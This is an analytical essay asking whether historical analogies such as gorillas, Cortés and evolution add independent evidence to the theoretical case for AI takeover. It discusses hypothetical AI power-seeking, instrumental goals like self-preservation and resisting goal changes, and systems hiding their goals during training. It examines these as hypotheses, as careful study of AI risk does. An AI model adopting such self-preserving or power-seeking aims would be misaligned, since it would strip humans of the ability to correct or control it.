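# Do historical analogies add independent evidence to the theoretical case for AI catastrophe?

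## The two kinds of argument and why overlap between them matters

The case for AI catastrophe is that future AI systems, far more capable than people, could take control of the world and leave humanity dead or permanently powerless. Its defenders argue for it in two ways. Some start from general claims about goals, intelligence and power and work out what an advanced AI system would do. Others start from something that has already happened (humans displacing other species, small European forces overthrowing empires, evolution producing creatures that use contraception) and reason by analogy to AI. Most people who hear the case hear both kinds of argument, usually mixed together.

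Suppose someone hears the theoretical case first, and then a friend adds three analogies: gorillas, which are much stronger than people but survive only where people let them; Hernán Cortés in Mexico; and evolution. The listener now counts four reasons to worry, and worries more than after hearing the theory alone. But the theory already includes the claim that intelligence gives power, and the gorilla example may only illustrate that claim. The listener may therefore have heard fewer than four independent reasons.

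### The theoretical argument in five premises

Writers on AI risk cut the theoretical argument in different places. The following division keeps apart the steps to which people attach historical cases:

1. AI systems will come to exceed human abilities by a wide margin.
2. Training will give these systems goals that their designers did not intend, because optimizing a system for one thing tends to give it goals that only correlate with that thing (the proxy-goal premise).
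3. Such systems will in fact tend to seek power (the power-seeking premise).
4. They will be able to get it, because agents much more intelligent than others can gain power over them (the intelligence-to-power premise).
5. The result would be catastrophic for humanity.

"Power" here has the broad meaning that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives it in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It covers whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment, including money, computing hardware and political influence. The second premise is probably the least familiar of the five. Suppose engineers train a system to find its way out of mazes, and every training maze has a green arrow at the exit. The system may learn to look for green arrows, even though the engineers rewarded exactly what they wanted. In a maze where the arrow is somewhere else,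 it will then go competently to the wrong place.

Carlsmith's own version has six premises, each with a probability conditional on the ones before it. He estimates a 65% chance that by 2070 people will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power, make plans, and understand what power would do for those plans. He gives 80% to there being strong incentives to build them. He gives 40% to it being much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still attractive to deploy. He then gives 65% to some deployed systems seeking power at a cost to the world of more than a trillion dollars, 40% to this growing into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, and 95% to such an outcome being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%, though in May 2022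 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He doesn't present these figures as precise, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from roughly 1% to 40%.

Carlsmith's two 40% estimates are the lowest in his chain, and they are also where people turn to historical analogies. The earlier one combines the proxy-goal and power-seeking premises into a single claim about how hard it is to build a system that doesn't seek power. The later one is the closest in his list to the intelligence-to-power premise, though he conditions it on AI systems having already done enormous damage. If a reader raised the later estimate to 60% because of the gorilla analogy and left the others unchanged, the product would rise by half, from 5.1% to 7.7%. It therefore matters whether the analogy gave that reader any new evidence.

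A review of the philosophical literature by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, covers the same material under four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might succeed, why that could lead to catastrophe, and why anyone would deploy such systems. The last question has no counterpart among the five premises above, which presuppose deployment. The review also describes two routes to power besides the superior ability in the intelligence-to-power premise. Software is easy to copy, so AI systems could prevail by numbers, and people may hand power over voluntarily because the systems are useful, as when a military gives them control of its drones. A reader could therefore reject the intelligence-to-power premise and still expect AI systems to end up with a great deal of power. Stories about clever and stupid species don't bear directly on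 either of these two additional routes.

The review ends by calling the main questions "unsettled", which seems fair. It also points out that the arguments assume AI systems will have goals at all. A good part of the list of objections in Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) concerns this assumption. She describes machines that reliably work toward some result in a familiar setting, such as a robot that tidies a house using a huge set of if-then rules, but never look for new ways to reach that result or try to make themselves more consistent. An economy full of such machines might contain very little that seeks power. Most of the historical cases don't help test the assumption, because apes, humans and conquistadors already had goals. Evolution is the exception, because it has no foresight but produced creatures that plan.

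The whole argument can be stated without mentioning a historical event. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) comes close to doing this. It starts with the difficulty of specifying what people want and moves through instrumental goals and rapid self-improvement to a system that resists correction and that humans cannot outwit. The only precedent it cites is King Midas. Because the argument can be made without history, any history added afterwards can seem like extra evidence.

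### What the two general theses leave open

Two theses do most of the work in the theoretical argument, and each of them establishes less than people often take from it.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, formulated the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis depends heavily on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An agent could use excellent planning to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom deliberately leaves open whether we should call such an agent rational or wise.

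Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, whose objection Bales and colleagues discuss, accept the thesis for intelligence in this thin sense. But they argue that a machine would threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind of intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its own goals, and that such a machine would move toward ethical coherence. The reply in the review is that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such reflection. That reply is reasonable, but it is a historical argument within a theoretical one, which illustrates how hard it is to keep the two kinds apart.

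If the orthogonality thesis is true, we cannot assume that a clever enough machine will see what is good and do it. But the thesis does not show which goals are likely. Bostrom says explicitly that it concerns what is logically possible, and Carlsmith, crediting the point to the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that intelligence and particular goals could still be strongly correlated in practice. Since the goals of real systems come from training, we need to ask which goals training tends to produce.

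On that question Grace is more hopeful than most. She points out that image generators, which learn from examples, almost never draw a face without a nose, though a person writing down the rules for a face might well forget to include one. A system that learned human values that accurately might come close enough. She admits that nobody knows how close is close enough, and she makes an exception for a system that conceals its real goals during training, whose values could be almost anything. The orthogonality thesis doesn't address this dispute, because it is only the claim that bad goals are possible. Arguing that they are likely requires the proxy-goal premise, which is usually illustrated with evolution.

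The other thesis goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", or tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to protect oneself from harm and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom kept the idea but avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He observes that people with wildly different aims file their tax returns, yet nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

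His name for the idea is the instrumental convergence thesis: agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful. His list of such means runs to five:

- staying in existence
- keeping one's present goals from being altered
- improving one's own reasoning
- better technology
- more resources

A machine whose only aim is to calculate digits of pi will calculate fewer of them if somebody switches it off, and more if it has more computers. The machine needs no malice or ambition for this to be true. Bostrom's full statement makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that having these means would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals, in a wide range of situations. From this he infers the second, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Others distinguish the two as weak and strong forms of the thesis.

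An AI system might not pursue something even if it would be useful for its goals. Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim and describes how it might turn out false of a particular system. Suppose an AI system runs an electrical grid for two towns and has come to want all the electricity to go to one of them. It plans well toward this bad goal but never considers plans that involve seizing more control, perhaps because training punished such plans. Carlsmith thinks such a system would be tricky to produce, since it would have to keep overlooking something that is obvious from its own model of the world, but he doesn't rule it out. Bales and colleagues report that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow went through the proposed means one by one and found that some are plausibly convergent and others aren't.

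The thesis does not show that what is useful is also obtainable. A lottery win would be useful to almost everyone, but few people will get one. Bostrom notes that an agent may not benefit from expanding if it lacks the technology to gather resources easily or faces rivals of similar strength. Carlsmith points out that few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because for most the effort would be wasted, yet nearly anyone would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. How much power an agent seeks depends partly on how easily it can get it. This links premises 3 and 4, because evidence that intelligent agents can take power easily is also some evidence that they will try. An analogy offered for one of the five premises can therefore also bear on another.

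### Three analogies for three gaps

An argument from analogy reasons from a case people know about, the source case, to one they don't, the target case. In the three analogies below, the target case is advanced AI.

The species analogy compares human dominance over apes, extinct hominins and other animals to possible AI dominance over humans. Gorillas and chimpanzees are physically stronger than people, but their future depends on human decisions, apparently because humans are more intelligent. People use the analogy to support the intelligence-to-power premise. Carlsmith, who goes on to defend a substantial level of concern, calls the chimpanzee version "suggestive, but far from airtight".

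The conquest analogy compares AI takeover to a group of humans overpowering other humans. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred men, and two years later he and his local allies captured the Aztec capital. The analogy is meant to show that a modest initial advantage can be enough to take over a much larger society, so it again concerns the ability to get power. But the conquistadors also sought power, so the case tends to make the power-seeking premise seem more plausible as well.

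The evolution analogy supports the proxy-goal premise. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but it produced people who want sex, status and freedom from injury, and who will use birth control or stay childless for a career. Training selects AI systems for performance in a broadly similar way, so they too may end up with goals that merely accompanied good performance.

### How to count evidence that overlaps

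Probability theory gives an exact way to state the listener's question about how many reasons there are, and the tools needed are simple enough to illustrate with newspapers.

Suppose there is a rumour that a town's factory will close, and a resident thinks the chance is 20%. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so the resident's prior odds, meaning the odds before any news arrives, are 1 to 4. Then the morning paper reports that the factory will close. There was perhaps an 80% chance of such a report if the factory is really closing, and a 10% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false, which here is 80 divided by 10, or 8. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives new odds of 8 to 4, which is 2 to 1, or a probability of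 about 67%.

In the evening a second paper carries the same story. If its reporter found the story independently, and the paper is as reliable as the first, the resident should multiply the odds by 8 again to get 16 to 1, or 94%. But if both papers reprinted the same wire service report without checking it, then given that the morning paper ran the story, the evening paper was about equally likely to run it whether or not the factory is closing. The second article's likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the resident should stay at about 67%.

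For a claim $H$ and two observations $E_1$ and $E_2$, the general rule is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(\neg H \mid E_1, E_2)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid H, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid \neg H, E_1)}$$

where $\neg H$ means that $H$ is false. The thing to notice is the $E_1$ in the last fraction. The second observation has to be judged by someone who already knows the first. One may drop that $E_1$, and use the second observation's ordinary likelihood ratio, only when the two are conditionally independent: once we fix whether $H$ is true, learning the first tells us nothing more about whether to expect the second. Two reporters who work separately come close to meeting this condition. Two papers with one wire report don't, however different their headlines look.

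In the middle case, which matters most for the analogies, the evening editor reads the wire report and telephones the factory before printing it. Suppose this paper prints the story 90% of the time when the wire report is right and 45% of the time when it is wrong, because the call catches half of the errors and a lack of space sometimes keeps the story out either way. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the resident's odds rise from 2:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. The second article adds evidence only because the editor made the call.

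Overlap matters more when there are four reasons. Suppose someone starts with a 5% probability of AI catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 19, and gives each reason an arbitrary likelihood ratio of 3. If the reasons are conditionally independent, the odds become 81 to 19, or 81%. If all four restate the same reason, the odds become 3 to 19, or about 14%. Neither figure is an estimate of the actual risk. But a disagreement over whether to count the gorilla analogy as a separate reason can change the total more than a fairly large disagreement over how convincing the analogy is.

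A theoretical argument and a historical analogy can rest on the same evidence, so it helps to ask why someone believes the theory's premises. Carlsmith is a good case to check because he sets out his reasons in order. He starts by claiming that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for transforming the world, and he supports this with things he says no other species could have made, such as Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and an open-pit copper mine. A reader who accepts on these grounds that intelligence leads to power, and then hears the analogy to humans and gorillas, has been given human dominance as evidence twice.

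Carlsmith also uses evolution as one of several examples of how a search for good performance can produce the wrong goals. The others include the maze and a computer simulation in which evolved creatures became so attached to the trees that hid them from predators that they starved rather than leave them. The overlap is only partial, since a reader could drop the human case and still have the others. With power-seeking, there may be no overlap in this direction. Carlsmith explicitly bases his argument on the usefulness of power for pursuing objectives, rather than inferring that AI systems will seek power because humans do. A reader can see that power is useful in this way without relying on historical examples.

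The listener's four reasons amount to more than one independent reason, but almost certainly fewer than four. The exact count depends on which premise each analogy is supposed to support and on what made that premise believable before the analogy was added. An analogy counts as a separate reason only if the history contains information that the general premise did not, a requirement known as non-redundancy.

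## How to tell whether an analogy adds evidence

Checking an analogy for non-redundancy takes four steps:

1. Name the source case and the target case.
2. List the similarities and differences between them.
3. State the bridging premise, which is the background claim that licenses carrying a conclusion from the source case to the target case.
4. Ask whether the bridging premise, together with what we already know about the target case, gives the conclusion without any help from the source case.

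If the answer to the last question is yes, the source case adds no evidence for someone who accepts the bridging premise. People who offer analogies rarely state a bridging premise, so whoever runs the check usually has to supply one. It should be the weakest claim that makes the inference work, because a stronger one can make almost any analogy look redundant.

### Laying out the comparison

The philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies in a table with two columns, one for the source case and one for the target case. Paul Bartha, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), applies her table to an argument that Thomas Reid made in 1785. Reid thought other planets might well have inhabitants, since they resemble Earth in several ways. With Mars as the target case, and with one difference that was not part of Reid's argument, the table looks like this:

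| | Earth (source case) | Mars (target case) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities | orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| | has a moon | has moons |
| | turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
| | subject to gravity | subject to gravity |
| Difference | mostly above freezing | mostly far below freezing |
| Conclusion | supports life | may support life |

Hesse called a comparison across a row a horizontal relation, and a connection between entries in the same column a vertical relation. The fact that Earth and Mars both have moons is a horizontal relation. Any connection between Earth's moon and life on Earth would be a vertical relation, and Reid's argument depends much more on whether connections like that exist.

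The economist John Maynard Keynes named the groups of rows in the table. The positive analogy consists of the features we know the two cases share, and the negative analogy of the features we know they don't. The neutral analogy consists of known features of the source case that the target case may or may not share. The conclusion always starts in this third group. When the target case is an AI system that nobody has built yet, the neutral analogy is very large, and anyone filling in the table will be tempted to move entries out of it too early.

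An analogy's strength depends on its vertical relations, so adding rows of similarities doesn't always increase it. Davies and Russell's 1987 paper *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* gives a simple example. If you find that a red robin's legs are longer than its beak, you can expect the same of the next red robin, but if you find a scratch on its beak, you can't expect a scratch on the next one. The two birds are equally similar in both arguments, so the amount of similarity can't explain why only the first argument is good. The vertical relations explain it, because a robin's species strongly influences its proportions but not whether its beak is scratched.

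Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal. Bartha considers this too strict and offers a guess by Benjamin Franklin as a counterexample. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including colour, crooked path and smell, and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too. It was a good guess, even though he knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and the attraction. But the species, conquest and evolution analogies all rest on causal claims, for instance that people dominate gorillas because people are more intelligent. So it seems fair to apply Hesse's condition to these analogies and ask whether the shared feature produced the outcome.

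### Two cars worth $3,500

The central example in the 1987 paper concerns two used cars. Bob and John each own a 1982 Mustang GLX V6 hatchback. If John's car is worth about $3,500, then Bob's very probably is too. But if John's car is red, nobody should conclude that Bob's car is red. Both arguments have the same form:

$$\frac{P(S) \wedge Q(S) \qquad P(T)}{Q(T)}$$

Here $S$ is the source case (John's car), $T$ is the target case (Bob's car), $P$ is the property they share (being that model of Mustang) and $Q$ is the property the argument carries over from $S$ to $T$ (being worth about $3,500, or being red). The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and the line means "therefore". Both arguments have the same form and true premises, so something we know about cars in general must make one good and the other bad.

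Davies and Russell divide the search for this background knowledge into two problems. The justification problem is to find knowledge that makes the conclusion follow when we add it to the premises. The non-redundancy problem is to find knowledge that doesn't imply the conclusion when we combine it with information about the target case alone.

The obvious candidate is a general rule:

$$\forall x\,(P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x))$$

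The symbol $\forall x$ means "for every $x$" and $\Rightarrow$ means "if the first, then the second", so the rule is that all $P$ are $Q$. In the example, every Mustang of this kind is worth about $3,500. This rule completely solves the justification problem, but it fails the non-redundancy requirement because Bob could apply it directly to his own car without mentioning John's.

What Bob actually knows before he talks to John is weaker. He knows that cars of the same model, year and condition have about the same value, but he doesn't know what the value is. In the simplest case this knowledge has the form

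$$\forall x\,(P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x)) \;\vee\; \forall x\,(P(x) \Rightarrow \neg Q(x))$$

where $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". Either all of these Mustangs are worth about $3,500 or none of them are. Bob can't get a price out of this by looking at his own car. John's car eliminates the second possibility, and then the conclusion follows. The rule therefore solves both problems.

Davies and Russell call such a claim a determination rule: $P$ determines whether $Q$ holds, without our having to know in advance which way. They also give a form for quantities that can take many values:

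$$\forall x, y\;\bigl(F(x) = F(y) \Rightarrow G(x) = G(y)\bigr)$$

Now $x$ and $y$ are any two cars, $F$ is everything that determines a car's value (make, model, design, engine, condition and year), and $G$ is the value itself. Two cars with the same $F$ must have the same $G$, whatever that value is. The argument about red paint fails because the same model comes in many colours, so a car's model doesn't determine its colour.

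Stuart Russell, who did this work as a student, later named the gorilla problem, a version of the species analogy. According to Campanella (2024), the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage about ten million years ago. Russell asks why people would fare any better than gorillas if they created something substantially more intelligent than themselves (You On AI Field Guide, *Stuart Russell*).

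Let $P(x)$ mean that $x$ is much more intelligent than the agents around it, and let $Q(x)$ mean that $x$ can gain power over them. The rule that all $P$ are $Q$ is the intelligence-to-power premise. Someone who uses it as the bridging premise can apply it directly to AI, so the gorillas are unnecessary, just as John's car would be if Bob owned a price guide. The gorillas matter only if the bridging premise is weaker, for example that whatever trait put humans in charge of other primates would also put machines in charge of humans. That premise leaves open which trait it was, so we have to look at primates to find out.

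### When the rule has exceptions

Historical rules are never as reliable as price guides. *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance* (Davies 1988) extends the idea to rules with exceptions. Switzerland, India and Canada each have more than one native language, but nationality is still a very good guide to a person's native language. If you meet somebody from a country you know nothing about, the next person you meet from that country will probably have the same native language.

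Davies's name for this weaker relation is uniformity, and he measures it as

$$U(G \mid F) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} w_i \,\Pr\bigl\{G(x) = G(y) \mid F(x) = F(y) = P_i\bigr\}$$

His example is a traveller on a desert island who sees a green bird of an unfamiliar species, a "shreeble", and wonders whether the next shreeble will be green. $F$ is a bird's species and $G$ its colour. The traveller already knows $p$ species, and $P_i$ is one of them. The $\Pr$ term is the chance that two birds of that species have the same colour. The weight $w_i$ adjusts for sample quality, and equals 1 if we know nothing about that quality.

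Suppose the traveller knows ten species. In nine of them, two birds match in colour 95% of the time, and in the tenth they match 15% of the time. The average is 87%, so the traveller can be fairly confident about the next shreeble's colour. Davies averages over species rather than individual birds because, if the tenth species were extremely common, an average over birds would be close to 15%, even though a new species is much more likely to resemble the other nine.

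The strength of an argument from one case depends on what we know about other cases of the same kind. Seeing one green shreeble is informative about the colour of the others because the traveller knows from other species that most keep to one colour. This is a problem for the historical cases in the AI debate, because there are few comparable cases to average over, and people who disagree about AI also tend to disagree about which cases are comparable.

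High uniformity isn't enough either. Davies points out that the colour of a person's shirt "determines" how many steps the Statue of Liberty has, because the number of steps never changes. To exclude such connections, he defines relevance as the difference between the uniformity and the chance that two cases picked at random match, regardless of $F$. If two birds of the same species match in colour 87% of the time, but two birds picked at random match 80% of the time, species adds only 7 percentage points. Someone who cites an empire that fell to a small invading force as an analogy should likewise find out how often similar empires fell without such an invasion.

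### Objections to determination rules

One objection is that determination rules turn every analogy into a deductive argument with a missing premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the resulting arguments are valid and do use the source case, but that justifying the determination rule is at least as difficult as justifying the original analogy.

Medicine illustrates the difficulty. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds for their effect on spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He conjectured that it might share morphine's narcotic effects, and later tests showed that it was an effective painkiller. Schaumann had no rule stating what determines whether a drug relieves pain. Researchers who test drugs on animals usually don't know all the relevant factors,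 and one purpose of the tests is to catch reactions that no theory predicted.

Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, reply that a rule can serve as a standard even when nobody is sure of it. An analogy is as strong as the rule behind it is probable. They describe four situations:

- We are almost certain of the rule. If your Renault Twingo costs well under $10,000, mine will too.
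- We find the rule fairly probable. Bjorn and Anna are Swedish students at Australian universities, and Bjorn speaks fluent English, so Anna probably does.
- We have no idea how probable the rule is. Earth has life and Mars resembles Earth in some ways, so it may be worth looking for life on Mars.
- We are almost certain that the rule is false. My cat has a tail and is kind, so a tiger, which also has a tail, must be kind.

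On their account, if we are 80% sure of the rule about Swedish students, we should be 80% sure that Anna speaks fluent English. But 80% is only a minimum, because she might speak it fluently even if the rule is false. If there is a 50% chance that she would, the total is 90%. The reply still seems to answer the objection, because an argument from an uncertain rule isn't deductive in any troubling sense, and new information can overturn it. The AI analogies probably fall somewhere between the examples of Anna's English and life on Mars.

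Walliser and colleagues also object that nobody could learn a rule of the form "either all $P$ are $Q$ or none are". Each Mustang you check either has the price in question or doesn't, so your observations will lead you to believe either that all Mustangs have it or that none do, and then the source case is redundant again. They think people instead learn a rule about whole families of properties. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, you open many bags of marbles, find that each bag contains a single colour, and come to expect that every bag is uniform. One red marble from a new bag then indicates that the rest of that bag is red.

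This improves on the "all or none" formula, but it seems a little unfair as a criticism of Davies and Russell. Their formula with $F$ and $G$ already covers the marbles if $F$ is the bag and $G$ is the colour. They also list learning from instances as one way to acquire a rule, though they admit that this part of the work was unfinished.

Other philosophers don't reduce analogies to rules. In *Analogical reasoning*, Douven, Verheyen and colleagues (2025) develop an approach that Rudolf Carnap began late in life, which treats analogy as a form of non-deductive reasoning that gives special weight to similarity. The check for redundancy applies whichever view is right, because a listener can count the same fact twice even if similarity is what makes an analogy persuasive.

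### Assuming a premise or supporting it

An analogy can be related to a premise of the theoretical argument in three ways.

- **It assumes the premise.** The speaker needs the premise in order to get from the source case to AI, so the analogy adds no weight.
- **It supports the premise.** The source case is a reason to believe the premise, so the analogy adds real weight, but only to that premise.
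- **It bears on a different premise.** The analogy may then be new evidence even if it is redundant for the premise that the speaker had in mind.

Much of the dispute over historical analogies comes from confusing analogies that support a premise with analogies that assume it. The two are easy to confuse because the same words can express either. Suppose Nadia has never considered whether intelligence gives power. Her friend Tom tells her about the gorillas, and she becomes more confident that it does, so for her the gorillas support the premise. She then asks Tom why he chose gorillas rather than mosquitoes, which people have never managed to get rid of despite being far more intelligent. Tom answers that mosquitoes must be a special case, since more intelligent agents can generally gain power over others. He is now using the premise to decide which cases count. If he also offers the gorillas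 as evidence for the premise, his argument is circular.

So a critic who says that the gorilla analogy simply assumes that intelligence gives power is right about Tom's use of it but wrong about Nadia's, even though the facts about gorillas are the same for both. Whether an analogy is redundant depends on how a person uses it and what they already believed.

A source case may add no evidence even when the premise is uncertain. Suppose Tom is 70% sure that any agent much more intelligent than others can gain power over them. Walliser and colleagues note that someone in his position can apply this figure directly to the target case without mentioning a source case. Whether the gorillas add evidence depends on how Tom arrived at 70%. If he got there by abstract reasoning about planning and technology, and considering the gorillas would raise the figure to 75%, then they are evidence for the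 premise. If he already had human dominance in mind when he settled on 70%, they shouldn't raise it at all.

One test is to imagine that the source case had been different. Suppose archaeologists discovered that humans came to dominate other apes before becoming more intelligent than them. If Tom's confidence in the premise wouldn't change, the gorillas weren't part of his evidence for it. If it would fall, he has already counted them as evidence and shouldn't count them again when he moves from the premise to the conclusion about catastrophe.

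Support for one premise also has a limited effect on the whole argument. In a chain of probabilities like Carlsmith's, if a premise already has a probability of 80%, even a perfect analogy can only raise it to 100%, which multiplies the total by 1.25. The analogy doesn't support the other premises unless it separately bears on them, as the conquest analogy may bear on the power-seeking premise. An analogy therefore has to be checked against each premise separately, because it can pass for one and fail for another.

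There is a further complication, which is that nearly everyone knew about gorillas before hearing the analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general problem for analogies in probability theory. If $K$ is a person's background knowledge, $E$ is the fact about the source case, and $K$ already includes $E$, then

$$P(H \mid E, K) = P(H \mid K)$$

and learning $E$ "again" can't change the probability of any hypothesis $H$. Taken literally, this means that no familiar historical fact could ever be evidence for anything new.

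A common response is that people may revise their initial probabilities when they realize that an old fact is relevant. Alison Wylie, a philosopher who works on archaeology, calls this "mobilizing old data as new evidence". However, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that anyone who follows a fixed rule for becoming more confident without new evidence will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Defenders of such revisions therefore don't offer a rule. Still, the response fits how people think. Someone can know for years that gorillas survive only where people let them and never connect this with AI. Making that connection for the first time can reasonably change the person's mind, but hearing the story repeated shouldn't change it further.

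### Evidence, illustration and discovery

Many people who mention gorillas aren't offering evidence. Walliser and colleagues distinguish three uses of analogies: didactic (giving people a simple picture of something complicated), heuristic (suggesting a possibility worth exploring), and argumentative (supporting a belief). An analogy that completely fails the check for redundancy can still be excellent for explaining to a newcomer the premise that intelligence leads to power.

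Scientists have long used analogies heuristically. Charles Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection "in some very slight degree, in itself probable". He then asked whether the hypothesis explained a large number of other facts, and he relied on those facts for most of his case. Franklin ended his list of similarities between lightning and electricity with "Let the experiment be made." Used this way, an analogy makes a hypothesis plausible enough to investigate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this kind of plausibility, which a hypothesis either has or lacks, from a degree of probability, and says that it is difficult to translate one into the other. A person can therefore accept that the gorilla analogy makes AI takeover worth taking seriously and still not know whether to raise their estimate of its probability from 5% to 6%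 or to 20%.

Heuristic analogies can also mislead. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and spent many years looking for regular patterns, like those of musical overtones, in the light that atoms emit. Quantum mechanics later explained the light in a different way. The analogy had guided their research but provided no evidence about what they would find.

In conversation, people switch between using an analogy as evidence and using it as an illustration without noticing. A speaker may present the gorillas as a reason to expect catastrophe. When someone objects that AI differs from a species, the speaker may reply that the example was only an illustration. That may well be true, in which case a listener who became more worried because of the gorillas should become less worried again.

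### A checklist

A reader can put the following questions to the species, conquest and evolution analogies:

1. What are the source case and the target case, and for which premise of the theoretical argument does the speaker offer the analogy?
2. Which similarities and differences matter for the conclusion, and did the shared feature cause the outcome in the source case?
3. What is the weakest bridging premise that would carry the conclusion over to AI?
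4. Does the bridging premise already give the conclusion when we apply it directly to AI? If so, the analogy adds no weight.
5. If it doesn't, what information did the source case supply, and would a different outcome there have led to a different conclusion?
6. Why did the listener believe the theoretical premise beforehand? If the reason was the same piece of history, the listener has already counted it.
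7. How did other cases of the same kind turn out, and how often does the outcome occur without the shared feature?
8. Would we expect the source case to look any different if the conclusion about AI were false? (The AI researcher Quintin Pope presses this question against the evolution analogy.)
9. Does the analogy bear on any other premise, and how does it do on these questions there?
10. Would the speaker become less confident if the history turned out to be wrong? If not, the speaker is using it as an illustration.

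## Human dominance over other species, and the premise that intelligence gives power

People who work on AI risk often call the species analogy the "second species argument". In AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set it out in three steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals, to the point of driving some of them extinct, primarily because of superior cognitive abilities.
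2. A new "species" that surpassed us cognitively would therefore take the future out of human hands, and most of what could have made that future valuable would be lost.
3. AI will become that species.

Hardly anyone disputes the observation in the opening step, that when people and animals need the same land, people nearly always get it. The step's explanation, that people get it because they are cognitively more capable, is the premise that intelligence gives power applied to a single case. Anyone who accepts the explanation only because they already hold that premise is arguing in a circle, as Tom did. So we need to know whether anything else supports the explanation.

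Most defenders of the analogy claim less than these three steps. Russell poses the gorilla problem only as a question. Bostrom, in a 2015 talk that AI Impacts quotes, asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals never "flicked the off switch to humanity", although they had reasons to. He answered that humans can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would do this better than we do. Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, is more specific about how intelligence leads to control. He argues that it lets humans coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, and he expects AI systems to become better than people at the tasks by which we keep control.

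Carlsmith gave a very short version of this argument in 2024. Its premise is that advanced AI systems would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition pump (a story that makes a conclusion easier to feel), and he often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. Because the premise already includes "more powerful than humans", this version assumes that intelligence gives power instead of arguing for it, and helps the listener imagine what would follow.

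### People, gorillas and machines side by side

Hesse's table for the analogy might look like this:

| | Humans and gorillas (source case) | AI systems and humans (target case) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities | humans plan, learn and communicate much better than gorillas | AI systems may plan, learn and communicate much better than humans |
| | gorillas' physical strength did not save them | humans' bodies and numbers may not save them |
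| Differences | gorillas had no say in how humans turned out | people decide a great deal about how AI systems turn out |
| | gorillas have no language or science | humans have both |
| | humans never depended on gorillas | AI systems depend on power stations and chip factories that people run |
| Conclusion | humans control the future of gorillas | AI systems may control the future of humans |

Carlsmith gives most weight to the fact that chimpanzees did nothing to guide the evolution that produced humans, while humans will control many aspects of how they build AI systems and what powers they give them. He adds that this control may turn out to be inadequate.

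To apply to AI, the analogy needs at least the premise that whatever trait gave humans power over other primates would give AI systems with much more of it power over humans. That trait could be individual reasoning ability, accumulated culture, or population size.

### Does the more intelligent animal usually win?

If individual reasoning ability generally gave power, we would expect to see this in other animals too. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but haven't dominated them in any sense. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* adds that chimpanzees live alongside leopards and lions, which kill them fairly often. It also criticizes people who compare humans with chimpanzees for relying on a sample of one.

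Davies's traveller could generalize from one shreeble because most of the other birds he knew fitted the pattern. But in most pairs of animal species that come to mind, the more intelligent species seems to have no special control over the other, though nobody appears to have counted.

A defender could fairly answer that elephants hardly compete with moths and so have nothing to win, but this is less convincing for leopards. A better answer is that intelligence gives little power until it passes a threshold, perhaps the point at which animals can talk, make weapons and plan in large groups. The forum post's author thinks something like this is true of humans. But anyone who explains human dominance this way must also show that AI systems would pass a second threshold that humans have not. The author considers this an open question and hasn't seen a reason to be, say, 90% confident that they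 would. The comparison with gorillas is evidence only about the threshold that humans have already passed.

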